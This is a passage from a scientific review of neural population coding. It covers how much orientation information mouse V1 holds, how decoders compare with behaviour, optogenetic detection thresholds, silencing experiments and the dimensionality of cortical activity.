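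A shortage of trials could therefore plausibly explain much of the difference between these two groups. This explanation fits Kafashan and colleagues less well, because they had at least as many trials as neurons and corrected for bias. The weak point of their study is its extrapolation from fewer than 400 neurons.

Kafashan and colleagues suggest that information levelled off so late in the largest recordings because those were scanned slowly, at three scans a second compared with 30 in their own recordings. Slower scanning adds measurement noise to each neuron's signal, which can explain a larger N95 (see the theory section). But this noise would also make thresholds worse, and the slower recordings had much better thresholds.

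Groups extrapolating from the same recordings have also reached different conclusions. Stringer and colleagues saw no clear levelling off and projected a threshold of 0.1 degrees. Rumyantsev and colleagues reanalysed public data from that group with their regression method and found a plateau. Le and Wei found a small but positive shared error. Moosavi and colleagues concluded that information grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, with no ceiling. A recording of 20,000 neurons shows that V1 can hold far more information about orientation than the smaller studies estimated, but researchers still disagree about whether that information has a ceiling within V1.

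### Decoded precision and the behaviour of mice

If noise in V1 limits what an animal can see, the best decoder should be as precise as the animal. Rumyantsev and colleagues' narrow-angle experiment implies a d′ of 1 for gratings 4.8 degrees apart, close to the thresholds of 4.6, 5.7 and 6.9 degrees for three mice in an earlier behavioural study. A second comparison, based on the finest stripes that mice can see, also agreed. The researchers say the close match is probably fortuitous, because the stimuli differed and the recordings came from other animals.

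Stringer and colleagues put the behavioural threshold of mice at 20 to 30 degrees, almost 100 times the neural threshold. This ratio depends heavily on which behavioural study is used, because Kafashan and colleagues cite thresholds from 6.6 degrees to between 30 and 40 degrees. The neural threshold is only about 14 times lower than that of the best mouse in the comparison by Rumyantsev and colleagues, although the two thresholds are defined slightly differently. By either ratio, the decoder far outperforms the mouse. It also outperforms highly trained people, whose thresholds are about 1 degree.

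Stringer and colleagues looked for a mundane reason. All the following thresholds come from their full-circle data, where the starting value was 1.06 degrees:

- On trials when the mouse was not running, the threshold was 1.27 degrees.
- When they trained the decoder on the first half of a session and tested it on the second, it was 1.17 degrees.
- Shorter, smaller, moving, fainter and noisier gratings raised it to 1.86 degrees at most.

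Neighbouring visual areas gave nearly the same threshold as V1, so the information was not confined to V1. As described in the theory section, noise added at a later stage can overwhelm information held in low-noise directions. Here the information seems to have survived at least one further stage of processing.

Stringer and colleagues also asked whether an animal that learns one trial at a time could find such a good decoder. They simulated a learner that adjusts a weight for each neuron after every trial, and tested it on gratings within 2 degrees of the boundary. With only right-or-wrong feedback, it reached 81% correct, compared with 85% for a decoder fitted to all the trials at once. A simpler learner, which strengthened connections according to the correct answer and ignored its own errors, reached 66%. On an easier task, decoders that relied on the single best neuron, or on one example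 of each stimulus, scored between 65% and 90%, about as well as mice do. They conclude that the circuits that read V1, rather than noise in V1, limit a mouse's performance.

If that account is right, the match that Rumyantsev and colleagues found is a coincidence, and a mouse's behaviour is a poor guide to how much information V1 holds. Monkeys may differ, since the thresholds that Montijn and colleagues inferred from V1 were close to those of trained monkeys. Unlike the early work in MT, none of these comparisons measured neurons and judgements in the same animals on the same trials.

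### The ceiling compared with the size of V1

Kafashan and colleagues cite anatomical estimates of between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons in mouse V1. The table compares the estimates of N95 with that range. The last row combines the 0.50-degree error from Stringer and colleagues with the 0.26 degrees that Le and Wei estimated for the shared part.

| Basis of the estimate | N95 | Share of mouse V1 |
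|---|---|---|
| Rumyantsev and colleagues, from 2/ε | 7,600 to 14,250 | 1% to 5% |
| Kafashan and colleagues, at the ceiling measured with 10% contrast | about 13,000 | 2% to 5% |
| Kafashan and colleagues, for a threshold of 1 degree | about 48,000 | 7% to 17% |
| Stringer and colleagues, with the shared error from Le and Wei | about 1 million | more than all of V1 |

If the last row were correct, the whole of V1 would carry between 84% and 92% of its ceiling, and no large part of it would be redundant for fine judgements of orientation. The estimate of N95 is probably too high. The calculation uses 0.50 degrees as the lowest threshold that 20,000 neurons can reach, but the threshold was still falling as the researchers added trials. If these neurons carry more information than that threshold implies, they are closer to the ceiling and N95 is smaller.

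The shares in the other rows are probably too low, because a grating does not drive all of V1. Kafashan and colleagues calculate that the part of their stimulus shown at full strength covered 12.5% to 15% of V1, or roughly 35,000 to 98,000 neurons. As a share of those neurons, 48,000 is between half and more than 100%, and 13,000 is between 13% and 37%. All these figures are for randomly drawn neurons and a single variable, and a subset chosen for one discrimination may not serve another.

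## Behaviour, stimulation and loss of neurons

A decoder that uses 20,000 V1 neurons discriminates orientations far more precisely than a mouse does, so measuring the information in a population is not enough to determine how much of it the animal uses or how many neurons the animal could lose. Experimenters study these questions by relating the fluctuations of single neurons to an animal's decisions, activating a few chosen neurons, and silencing or destroying neurons.

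### Single neurons that predict decisions

Suppose a monkey repeatedly sees the same faint motion and has to report whether it goes left or right. Its answers vary although the stimulus does not. If a neuron that prefers rightward motion fires slightly more on the trials when the monkey answers "right", its activity is choice-related. Researchers measure this link with the choice correlation,

Cₖ = Corr(rₖ, ŝ | s),

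which is the correlation between the response rₖ of neuron k and the animal's estimate ŝ of the stimulus, with the true stimulus s held fixed.

Choice correlations that are large enough to measure suggest that neurons share noise. If the brain averaged 1,000 neurons with independent noise, each would have a choice correlation of only 0.03, and an experimenter would need about 4,000 trials to distinguish that from zero. With a noise correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the choice correlation rises to 0.32, because each neuron's fluctuations partly follow those of the whole population. But *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that a neuron that plays no part in the decision can still have a choice correlation if it shares noise with neurons that do.

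Pitkow and colleagues (2015), in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, argue that single neurons can predict choices only if little of the information that the population appears to hold reaches the decision. This could happen because the population contains information-limiting noise, which even a near-optimal decoder cannot remove. Alternatively, the population might hold plenty of information, but the brain might lose most of it by ignoring noise correlations when it decodes the neurons' activity.

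The pattern of choice correlations can separate these cases. An optimal reader uses the weights Σ⁻¹f′, so the covariance between each neuron and the estimate is proportional to that neuron's slope. It follows that

Cₖ = ϑ/ϑₖ,

where ϑ is the animal's discrimination threshold and ϑₖ is the threshold of an observer who sees only neuron k. All three quantities can be measured without recording the whole population.

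For example, the 1,000 neurons from the theory section have slopes that average 0.4 spikes per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1. The best decoder has a threshold of 1.1 degrees. If the brain used it, a neuron with a slope of 0.5, whose own threshold is 8 degrees, should have a choice correlation of 0.14, and one with a slope of 0.3 should have 0.08. If the brain averaged the counts instead, the threshold would be 3.2 degrees and both neurons would have a choice correlation of 0.32. The formula would predict 0.40 and 0.24, and this mismatch would show that the brain was not using the best decoder.

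Pitkow and colleagues applied this test to monkeys that judged which direction they were moving in. They recorded choice correlations in the vestibular and cerebellar nuclei, which process signals about balance and movement, and in MSTd, a motion-sensitive area of the cortex. The correlations were consistent with near-optimal reading of neurons whose shared noise limits information. Single neurons were also only slightly less accurate than the monkeys. According to Medical Xpress' *Study explains how output of single neurons can predict behavior* (2015), Pitkow concluded that the neurons mostly share the same information, but said that the study had not explored what the redundancy is for. He raised the possibility that it lets the brain reformat the same information for different problems.

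Nogueira, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying the most influential features of neural population responses*, reached a similar conclusion about readout using data from four monkeys and three tasks. They split d′ into two factors, the distance between the average responses to two conditions and the precision of the responses along the direction between those averages. They then resampled the recorded trials so that one factor varied while the other stayed nearly constant. Both factors predicted how well a decoder and the monkeys performed, whereas the average noise correlation and overall activity had little consistent effect. In one monkey, natural variation in the distance changed decoding performance by 5.8% and behavioural performance by 1.4%.

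The link with behaviour was weak, but it was about as weak in a simulation where an optimal decoder used 1,000 neurons and the analysis included only ten of them. A weak link is therefore compatible with near-optimal decoding, although a moderately poor decoder might also produce one.

### When prediction and silencing disagree

Heading judgements also show why choice correlations need a causal test. Neurons in VIP, another cortical area, predict a monkey's choices much better than neurons in MSTd. Yet inactivating MSTd impairs the judgements and inactivating VIP does not. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* shows that the data are consistent with the brain giving VIP either too little weight or too much.

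If the brain gives VIP little weight, VIP neurons predict choices mainly because they share noise with neurons that drive the decision. The other explanation is that the brain gives VIP too much weight. Suppose MSTd alone supports an estimate with an error of 2 degrees, VIP alone supports one with an error of 3 degrees, and the errors are independent. The best combination gives VIP a weight of 0.31 and has an error of 1.7 degrees. If the brain instead gives VIP a weight of 0.62, the error is 2 degrees, the same as with MSTd alone.

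Silencing VIP would then leave performance unchanged if the brain rescaled its use of MSTd, while silencing MSTd would raise the error to 3 degrees. The VIP estimate would correlate at 0.92 with the final judgement, compared with 0.38 for MSTd. An area can therefore influence every decision and hold information that the other area lacks, yet still appear dispensable when silenced. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* proposes measuring choice correlations during inactivation to test which explanation is right.

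### Training increases redundancy

The monkeys in most of these experiments had practised one task for weeks or months, and practice may make neurons redundant. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) recorded V4 neurons while two monkeys learned to tell horizontal from vertical patterns and, separately, to tell two oblique orientations apart. They measured redundancy as the linear Fisher information added by shuffling trials.

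Redundancy was close to zero when training began. By the end, each neuron shared about half of its information with others in the recorded group. The average noise correlation did not change consistently, so the usual pairwise measure would not have shown the effect. Each neuron carried more information than before. The group as a whole did not lose information, and in three of the four training periods it gained some. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise in redundancy to feedback. In their account, areas that form a judgement about the pattern send it back to V4, which spreads the same information over many neurons. They acknowledge that connections within V4 could also do this.

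Redundancy also depended on what the monkey was doing. Late in training, in three of the four periods, the same neurons were more redundant during the task than when the monkey passively viewed the patterns on the same day. Redundancy measured during one task is therefore weak evidence of whether those neurons duplicate one another at other times.

These results may help to reconcile the small pools estimated for trained monkeys with the large ones estimated for mice. By the scaling law of the theory section, a group that loses half its information to noise correlations is at its half-saturation size. In V4 that would be a few dozen units, compared with 400 or more neurons in the mouse recordings, where the animals had no task. Liu and colleagues also suggest that their result explains the puzzle that began with MT, and that a single neuron can perform about as well as the whole animal because,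 after training, much of the information it carries has come from other neurons.

### Shared noise that improves behaviour

Noise correlations can reduce the information in a population and still help the animal, if they make the remaining information easier for other neurons to use. Valente and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this in the posterior parietal cortex of mice, an area involved in decisions. They analysed calcium imaging from mice that either located a sound or weighed up a series of cues in a virtual maze. In the sound task, a linear decoder identified the stimulus on about 60% of trials. Shuffling the trials to remove the correlations raised this by 2.6 percentage points, so the correlations reduced information. However, the correlations were stronger when the mice chose correctly than when they made mistakes, the opposite of what would be expected if they harmed behaviour.

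Valente and colleagues then fitted a model of the mice's choices. The decoded stimulus had more influence on a choice when two groups of neurons, or the same population at two moments, indicated the same answer. This was true even when the answer was wrong, so the mice made more errors in those cases. Correlations make such agreement more common. In the fitted model, the benefit of agreement outweighed the information lost to correlations, and removing the correlations made performance worse.

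A plausible mechanism is that a neuron responds mainly to input spikes that arrive within about 5 to 10 milliseconds of one another. For example, a neuron might have ten inputs and fire only if at least five of them spike in the same 10-millisecond window. Each input spikes in 20% of windows when a sound comes from the left and in 10% when it comes from the right. For a one-second period, the table compares independent inputs with the extreme case in which all ten always spike together.

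| Inputs | d′ from adding up all input spikes | Output spikes, left and right | d′ from output spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8.9 | 3.3 and 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Perfectly correlated | 2.8 | 20 and 10 | 2.8 |

The correlated inputs contain much less information than independent ones, but the receiving neuron transmits more of it. Independent inputs rarely coincide, so the neuron loses most of the information they carry. A decoder fitted on a computer does not need its inputs to coincide, which is one reason why decoded information can be a poor guide to behaviour.

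The evidence for a benefit is still indirect, because nobody removed the correlations from a working brain. Attention might both strengthen correlations and improve performance, although the effect remained after Valente and colleagues controlled for the animals' running. The effect was much smaller in auditory cortex. If the result holds, some redundancy in the cortex helps transmit information, and a population without it would need a different kind of readout.

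### How few neurons an animal can detect

Stimulation experiments avoid the ambiguity of correlations because the experimenter causes the activity. Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to report weak electrical stimulation of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and then stimulated one neuron at a time. The rats responded more often than on trials without stimulation. In experiments of this kind, stimulating many of the neurons has no effect, and the strongest effects come mainly from cells that are probably inhibitory.

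Optogenetics lets researchers stimulate chosen groups of neurons. The neurons carry a light-sensitive protein, and a laser split into many small spots activates only the selected cells. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, used this method in the part of the mouse somatosensory cortex that serves the whiskers. Mice earned sugar water by licking when they detected the stimulation. They learned the task first with light that activated the area broadly, then with stimulation of 200 targeted neurons. They licked on 88% of trials when the 200 neurons were stimulated and on 11% of trials with no stimulation.

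The experimenters then targeted groups of 5 to 200 neurons and used calcium imaging to count the neurons that responded, a little under half of those targeted. Across 11 sessions with six mice, detection began to rise at about 14 active neurons, reached half of its range at 22 and levelled off near 37. Detection had covered only 10% of that range at the threshold of 14, so the mice still missed most stimulations of that size. Each of the 14 neurons fired about ten extra spikes, for a total of about 140. In an earlier experiment with less precise light, the threshold was about 60 neurons and 300 spikes.

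Marshel, Kim and colleagues, in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), tested whether artificially activating neurons could replace showing a particular image. They found V1 neurons that preferred either horizontal or vertical gratings and trained mice to respond to one orientation but not the other. When they activated the neurons that preferred one orientation, with no grating on the screen, the mice responded as they had been trained to for that orientation. Smaller groups in layer 5, which sends much of the cortex's output, worked as well as larger groups in layers 2 and 3. Medical Xpress' *Stanford team stimulates neurons to induce particular perceptions* (2019) reports that Karl Deisseroth, who led the work, put the number of cells needed at about 20 and asked why random activity does not then make us hallucinate all the time.

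Part of the answer may be that the stimulation is unlike random activity. It adds about ten spikes to each of 14 neighbouring cells within a fraction of a second, which is a strong and tightly grouped signal. The surrounding network also counteracts the added activity. Dalgleish and colleagues found that activating more neurons suppressed more of their neighbours, which kept the overall balance of activity close to normal.

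### Why the other neurons may still be needed

The low threshold of 14 or 20 neurons in these experiments suggests that the brain monitors a large number of neurons and is sensitive to a change in any small group of them. It does not imply that a mouse could do without the rest of its neurons. The mice in Dalgleish and colleagues' experiment could detect many different groups. An animal that relied on a few special neurons would have missed most of them. In a second set of experiments, detection rose from 17% to 28% between the first and second sessions, and the improvement was similar whether or not the experimenters stimulated the same cells.

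The threshold also constrains how the brain combines signals from these neurons. Suppose the brain added up the spikes of 10,000 neurons that each fire 0.5 spikes on average, with a variance equal to the mean. If their noise were independent, 140 extra spikes would give a d′ of 2. With a noise correlation of only 0.01 between every pair, the d′ would fall to 0.2, and the mouse would hardly notice the extra spikes. Animals that detect activity in 14 neurons must therefore combine signals from smaller groups of neurons, or cancel much of the shared noise.

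A few stimulated neurons may also influence behaviour by recruiting others. In untrained mice, Marshel and colleagues activated groups of about 30 neurons with the same orientation preference while imaging thousands of cells. Unstimulated neurons also became active, mostly those with a similar preference, and the pattern resembled the response to a real grating. If so, behaviour depends on many more cells than the laser stimulated. Dalgleish and colleagues saw no such spread as they stimulated more neurons, and the activity of unstimulated cells did not predict detection. This difference may arise because they chose cells without regard to tuning, and neurons with similar tuning connect to one another more strongly.

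Detection is also an easy task, in which the animal reports at most one bit. *Optoception* found that mice can learn to use stimulation of several brain regions as a cue, in some cases from a single pulse of light. A mouse may simply learn to notice that something unusual has happened in its brain. Recognising an object or guiding a paw through a gap requires distinguishing many possible patterns, and a detection threshold does not limit how many neurons that could take.

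### What silencing part of the cortex would show

Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, combined silencing with decoding. Mice judged the orientation of gratings shown for a tenth of a second or less. Most V1 neurons did not fire on most of these trials, and only about 11% distinguished the orientations better than chance. The researchers nevertheless estimated that a decoder would need only 50 to 100 neurons, less than 0.1% of V1, to match the mice.

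The experimenters then suppressed V1 with light on a random half of the trials. Accuracy fell in four mice but not in two control animals that lacked the light-sensitive protein. This result is consistent with the decoding estimate, because suppressing a whole area affects every copy of the information at once. Such suppression can show that the area matters, but not how many of its neurons are redundant.

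Silencing a known fraction of the neurons would be more informative, but the result would be harder to interpret than it seems. The table shows how much an animal's threshold for orientation should rise if a random fraction of 50,000 active V1 neurons fell silent and the brain reweighted the remaining ones. In the middle column, N* is 2,500. In the last column, there is no ceiling on information, but noise added after V1 raises the threshold from 0.37 degrees in V1 to 6.6 degrees in behaviour, roughly the gap between decoders and the best mice.

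| Neurons silenced | Independent noise in V1 | Ceiling in V1 | Independent noise in V1, large later noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.3% | below 0.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 216% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 900% | 139% | 15% |

If an animal performs a visual task almost as well after losing half its V1 neurons, the V1 code could be redundant, or it could have little redundancy and later circuits could be using its information poorly. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so the experimenter would also have to decode the surviving neurons to see whether they carry less information than the full population did.

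The same problem affects any attempt to infer the size of a population by matching neurons to behaviour. Such inferences rely on what *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* calls the "sensory noise" hypothesis. If later stages add noise or waste information, a decoder will match the animal's performance with fewer neurons than the animal uses. The estimate of 50 to 100 neurons from Sriram and colleagues therefore measures how much information the mice turned into correct choices, and the mice could have drawn that information from a much larger group.

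### Lost cells, duplicates and reorganisation

The calculation in the table also assumes that the surviving neurons respond as before, which is not always true. Peron and colleagues (2020) used a laser to destroy 10 to 20 touch-sensitive neurons in the somatosensory cortex of mice, a small share of those present. The responses of the remaining touch-sensitive neurons weakened markedly, most of all in cells that had responded similarly to the destroyed ones. Neurons with other preferences changed little. Similarly tuned cells, which would count as the most redundant in a decoding analysis, had been amplifying one another's signals.

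If an animal performs well after losing neurons, the time course of its performance can help to explain why. Duplicate cells would protect performance at once, as long as downstream neurons could use the surviving cells without relearning. If performance drops and then recovers over days or weeks, the brain has probably reorganised, by changing connections or by shifting the work to other areas. The recovery is then stronger evidence of the brain's ability to learn than of duplicate cells, and the reorganisation may impair performance on tasks that the experimenter does not test. The same distinction applies when engineers remove units from an artificial network with or without retraining it.

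In Sriram and colleagues' experiment, the light lasted a fraction of a second on randomly chosen trials, so the brain had little time to reorganise. The effects of longer inactivation are harder to interpret. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* cautions that the brain may change the weights it gives to other areas while one is inactive, so the change in threshold need not match what the inactive area normally contributes.

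Ageing and disease remove neurons over years, which gives the brain the most time to adapt. Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997) counted neurons in the brains of people who had died at different ages and found about 10% fewer in the neocortex at 90 than at 20. Many people function well with that loss, but it cannot be linked to a particular change in ability, because synapses, blood vessels and the insulation of nerve fibres also change with age. The effect of a 10% loss would also be hard to detect, because thresholds would rise by only about 5% even if the neurons' noise were fully independent.

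Parkinson's disease is a more dramatic example, because many of the dopamine-producing neurons in the substantia nigra, a small region of the midbrain, are already lost when problems with movement appear. Estimates of the share lost range from about a third to well over half. These neurons release dopamine over wide areas and do not encode fine details of a stimulus, so their tolerance of loss may not carry over to the cortex. The surviving neurons also release more dopamine, and the cells that receive it become more sensitive, so the share lost before symptoms appear overstates how many of these neurons a healthy brain could suddenly lose without symptoms.

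## How many dimensions cortical activity occupies

The experiments described so far measured how many neurons it takes to carry information about one variable or to support one judgement. But the same neurons respond to many other things, and two V1 neurons that carry the same information about orientation may respond differently to photographs, sounds or the animal's own movements. To describe this variety without choosing a variable in advance, neuroscientists estimate the dimensionality of population activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in which the activity varies. Some groups find that dimensionality levels off after they include a few thousand neurons, while another finds that it is still growing at a million.

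### Neurons, linear dimensions and curved surfaces

Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, distinguishes three quantities that neuroscientists call dimensionality. The ambient dimensionality of a recording is the number of neurons in it. The embedding dimensionality is the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity. The intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the activity lies, and it can be lower than the embedding dimensionality if that surface is curved. Perich compares such a surface to a printed page folded into an origami crane. The crane occupies three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to find any word on the paper.

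Orientation in V1 is a simple case. A grating looks the same after turning through 180 degrees, so the average responses to all orientations form a closed loop. The loop's intrinsic dimensionality is one, because one coordinate is enough to give a position on it, but it bends through more linear dimensions because each neuron responds only to a narrow range of angles. If the tuning curves are bell-shaped, evenly spaced and fall to half their height 14 degrees from the peak, as Stringer and colleagues found on average in mice, the loop occupies about 5 linear dimensions. Halving the width of the curves would raise this to about 11 without changing the intrinsic dimensionality.

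Perich's example from real recordings uses grid cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, which fire when the animal is at regularly spaced points in its surroundings. The activity of hundreds of these cells lay mostly in about six linear dimensions. Nonlinear analysis showed that, within those six, the activity stayed on the surface of a doughnut, where two coordinates specify a position. Those two coordinates were enough to decode the rat's location. But a downstream neuron that adds up weighted inputs works with the linear dimensions, and most of the dispute about the cortex concerns those.

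### The participation ratio

To count linear dimensions, researchers calculate the covariance matrix of the activity across many stimuli or moments and find its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activity along one of N perpendicular directions. The theory section used the same description for the noise around a single stimulus, but here the covariance usually includes everything that makes neurons vary, such as stimuli, movements and noise. Counting the eigenvalues above zero would be of little use, because noise gives every direction some variance. The participation ratio is a softer count:

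D = (Σλ)²/Σλ².

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, D equals k. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding a very small eigenvalue hardly changes D but raises a count of the nonzero eigenvalues by one.

The participation ratio depends on the correlations between neurons in a simple way. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the neurons' variances, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries of the covariance matrix. If every neuron has the same variance σ² and r² is the mean squared correlation between pairs, these sums are Nσ² and Nσ⁴[1 + (N − 1)r²]. Therefore

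D = N/[1 + (N − 1)r²].

As the number of neurons N grows, the dimensionality D approaches a ceiling of 1/r². If r² is 0.01, meaning correlations are typically about 0.1 in size, D is 91 for 1,000 neurons and cannot exceed 100 however many neurons are added.

This formula has the same form as the effective number of neurons in the theory section, with the squared correlation in place of the correlation. When every pair has a correlation of 0.1, averaging 1,000 neurons is only as reliable as averaging 9.9 independent ones, but their activity has a participation ratio of 91. Squaring removes the sign, so positive and negative correlations that average zero still limit the dimensionality.

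A ceiling on the participation ratio does not imply a ceiling on information. In that population, information about a stimulus grows in proportion to N as long as the neurons' slopes differ, even though D never exceeds 100. Information can also be close to a ceiling when the participation ratio is high. In the theory section's example, 7,600 neurons come within 5% of the information ceiling, but their noise has a participation ratio of about 7,300.

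The participation ratio also compresses a whole spectrum of eigenvalues into one number. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025) compare a population with eigenvalues of 7, 7 and 1 to one with eigenvalues of 9, 3 and 3. Both have a D of 2.27, although activity in the first lies mostly in a plane and activity in the second is stretched along a single direction. According to Chun and colleagues, the D largest directions usually hold 70% to 80% of the variance. One exception is a population of 1,000 neurons with a uniform correlation of 0.1, where D is 91 but the 91 largest directions hold only 18% of the variance, and it takes 889 to hold 90%.

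If one direction holds a fraction p of the variance, D cannot exceed 1/p², so a direction with 10% of the variance caps D at 100 no matter how many other directions there are. Noise that is private to each neuron raises D, even though the neurons respond to nothing new. Adding enough of it to double every neuron's variance halves all the correlations, which lowers r² from 0.01 to 0.0025 and raises the ceiling on D from 100 to 400.

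### Responses to natural images

One way to exclude noise is to show each stimulus twice and keep only the variation that repeats. In 2019, in a separate study from their work on gratings, Stringer and colleagues did this with about 10,000 V1 neurons in mice that viewed 2,800 photographs. They found the main directions of the activity and then estimated how much of the variance along each was due to the images. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, who include one of the researchers behind the experiment, summarise the result. The eigenvalues followed a power law,

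λₙ ∝ n^−α,

where n is an eigenvalue's rank and the exponent α was close to 1. The 10th direction therefore had about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the 100th about a hundredth.

A spectrum with an exponent of 1 has no obvious cutoff for counting dimensions. Over 10,000 dimensions, the first 10 hold 30% of the variance, the next 90 hold 23%, the next 900 another 23%, and the last 9,000 the remaining 24%. Keeping only the first 10 would discard most of the variance in the response to the images, and capturing 95% of it would require thousands of dimensions.

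Stringer and colleagues proposed that the exponent reflects a compromise. A flatter spectrum would use more dimensions and could represent more detail, but if it were too flat, a tiny change in an image could produce a completely different response. The limit on flatness is easiest to derive for a single variable, such as the orientation of a line. If the response along direction n rises and falls about n times as the line rotates through all its angles, its squared slope is proportional to n²λₙ. The sum of these terms over all directions, which measures how fast the whole response changes, is finite only if λₙ falls faster than n⁻³.

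For stimuli that vary in d independent ways, the exponent must exceed 1 + 2/d. When d is larger, more directions change slowly with the stimulus, so the spectrum can be flatter. The limit is 3 when d is 1, 1.2 when d is 10, and close to 1 for natural images, which vary in very many ways. On this account, V1 uses nearly as many dimensions as a smooth code allows.

Nassar and colleagues tested the idea in artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. During training, they added a penalty that pushed the activity of a layer of 2,000 units towards a 1/n spectrum. This made the network more resistant to small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Deeper networks did not always benefit. When the researchers flattened the spectrum of a middle layer, one type of network became fragile, and imposing a 1/n spectrum on its last layer did not repair it. The smoothness of a whole pathway therefore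 depends on every stage, not only the one an experimenter records from.

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, analysed the same seven V1 recordings and disputed the exponent. Noise tilts the directions that the original method estimates, so the method assigns some variance to the wrong rank. In simulations with realistic noise, the method made the spectrum look flatter than it was. Pospisil and Pillow instead estimated the averages of the eigenvalues, their squares and several higher powers, which can be done without bias even with fewer stimuli than neurons. They then looked for a spectrum that matched all of these averages.

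A single power law did not fit the eigenvalues, which fell with an exponent of about 0.5 over the first ten and about 1.2 after that. The tail is steeper than smoothness requires for natural images, which weakens the claim that V1 operates at the smoothness limit.

This makes V1 lower-dimensional by one measure and higher-dimensional by another. Capturing 75% of the variance takes 357 dimensions, compared with 902 for a 1/n spectrum, because the tail falls faster. The participation ratio is 1.68 times higher than for a 1/n spectrum, because the ten strongest directions are more nearly equal. The preprint reports both numbers, but the abstract of the published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes only a "substantially lower-dimensional representation".

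The ten strongest directions also measure redundancy. Each combines the activity of many neurons that respond to the same feature of an image, and its signal-to-noise ratio was on average 7.7 times that of a single neuron. Standard models of V1 often explained less than a quarter of the variation along the strongest direction, which means that many neurons share a response to features that nobody has yet identified.

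Brain scans of people who viewed natural scenes show similar spectra, although each point in a scan pools the activity of very many neurons. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) reports exponents close to 1 in most visual areas it covers, but a power law did not fit some higher areas well. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law that continues over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions.

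### Dimensions that level off

Much of the activity in the cortex differs each time a stimulus is repeated, and it continues when there is no stimulus. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, studied this activity in mice that stood or ran on a treadmill in front of a blank grey screen. Electrodes recorded between 125 and 520 neurons across the visual cortex in each of 26 sessions. The activity switched abruptly between states, some of which depended on whether the mouse was running, so the researchers used a statistical model to identify the states and measured the participation ratio within each.

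They used a version of the formula that allows neurons to have different variances:

D = N/[1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)].

Here m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, s is the standard deviation of the covariances and v is the standard deviation of the variances, each divided by the average variance. The sum m² + s² replaces r². Within a state, s was more than nine times as large as m, so the limit on dimensionality comes mainly from a wide mixture of positive and negative correlations. The average correlation between pairs, which most of the early recordings reported, is therefore a poor guide to dimensionality.

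Dahmen and colleagues extended the formula to larger populations and found that D levels off by a few thousand neurons. They checked this extrapolation in the frontal cortex with calcium imaging of up to 10,000 neurons. Predictions from random groups of 275 neurons agreed with the dimensionality measured in the large recordings, with a typical uncertainty of 28%.

The researchers trace the low dimensionality to recurrence, the connections through which cortical neurons influence one another. In their network models,

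D/N = (1 − R²)²,

where R measures the strength of this feedback and the network becomes unstable at R = 1. Signals reach any two neurons through many indirect paths when R is high, and these paths make some pairs strongly correlated and others strongly anticorrelated. An R of 0.5 gives a D of 56% of the number of neurons, an R of 0.8 gives 13% and an R of 0.9 gives 3.6%. The estimated R was above 0.8 in 93% of the states and above 0.9 in 17%, assuming a local network of 10,000 neurons. Dahmen and colleagues stress that the resulting dimensionality is low only in relation to the number of neurons, because it is still at least in the hundreds.

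Under the formula, a network twice as large has twice as many dimensions if R stays the same, because the covariance between any two of its neurons is weaker. The plateau appears when an experimenter samples more and more neurons from one existing network, so it does not imply that a larger cortex would have the same ceiling.

A network's dimensionality, D, changes with its state. Dahmen and colleagues found that D typically differed by about half its average value or more between two states in the same session. It tended to be lower when inhibitory neurons fired more, as their model predicts from how those neurons connect with the rest of the network.

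Wang and colleagues found a plateau across an entire brain. They imaged larval zebrafish, whose brains are small enough to record all at once, while the fish hunted or behaved spontaneously. Each recording contained about 2,000 small regions, most of which probably held several neurons. As they included more regions at random, the participation ratio rose and then approached

D∞ = (average variance)²/(average squared covariance),

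which is 1/r² when all the variances are equal. The whole spectrum also kept nearly the same shape in random samples of different sizes, so a small random sample resembled the entire brain. They found the same pattern of spectra in recordings from mice.

### Counts that keep growing

Manley and colleagues (2024) reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They imaged up to a million neurons across the cortex of head-fixed mice behaving spontaneously. According to a conference abstract on the work, listed by World Wide, about 16 dimensions contained half of the variance, and all of them were correlated with the animal's behaviour. The other half was spread over many more dimensions, most of which had no immediate connection with behaviour or sensory input. The total number of dimensions grew with the number of neurons without levelling off.

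Their software, *scaling_analysis*, counts dimensions differently, using shared variance component analysis. This method divides the neurons into two groups and finds patterns of activity in one group that accompany patterns in the other. It then checks whether each pair of patterns still varies together at moments not used to find it. Noise private to individual neurons fails this test. Each pair that passes counts as one dimension, however little variance it accounts for.

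The two methods can give very different dimensionalities for the same activity. If 16 dimensions hold half of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed 64, even if the other half is spread evenly over a million dimensions. The 16 strong dimensions make Σλ² so large that the weak ones barely affect the ratio.

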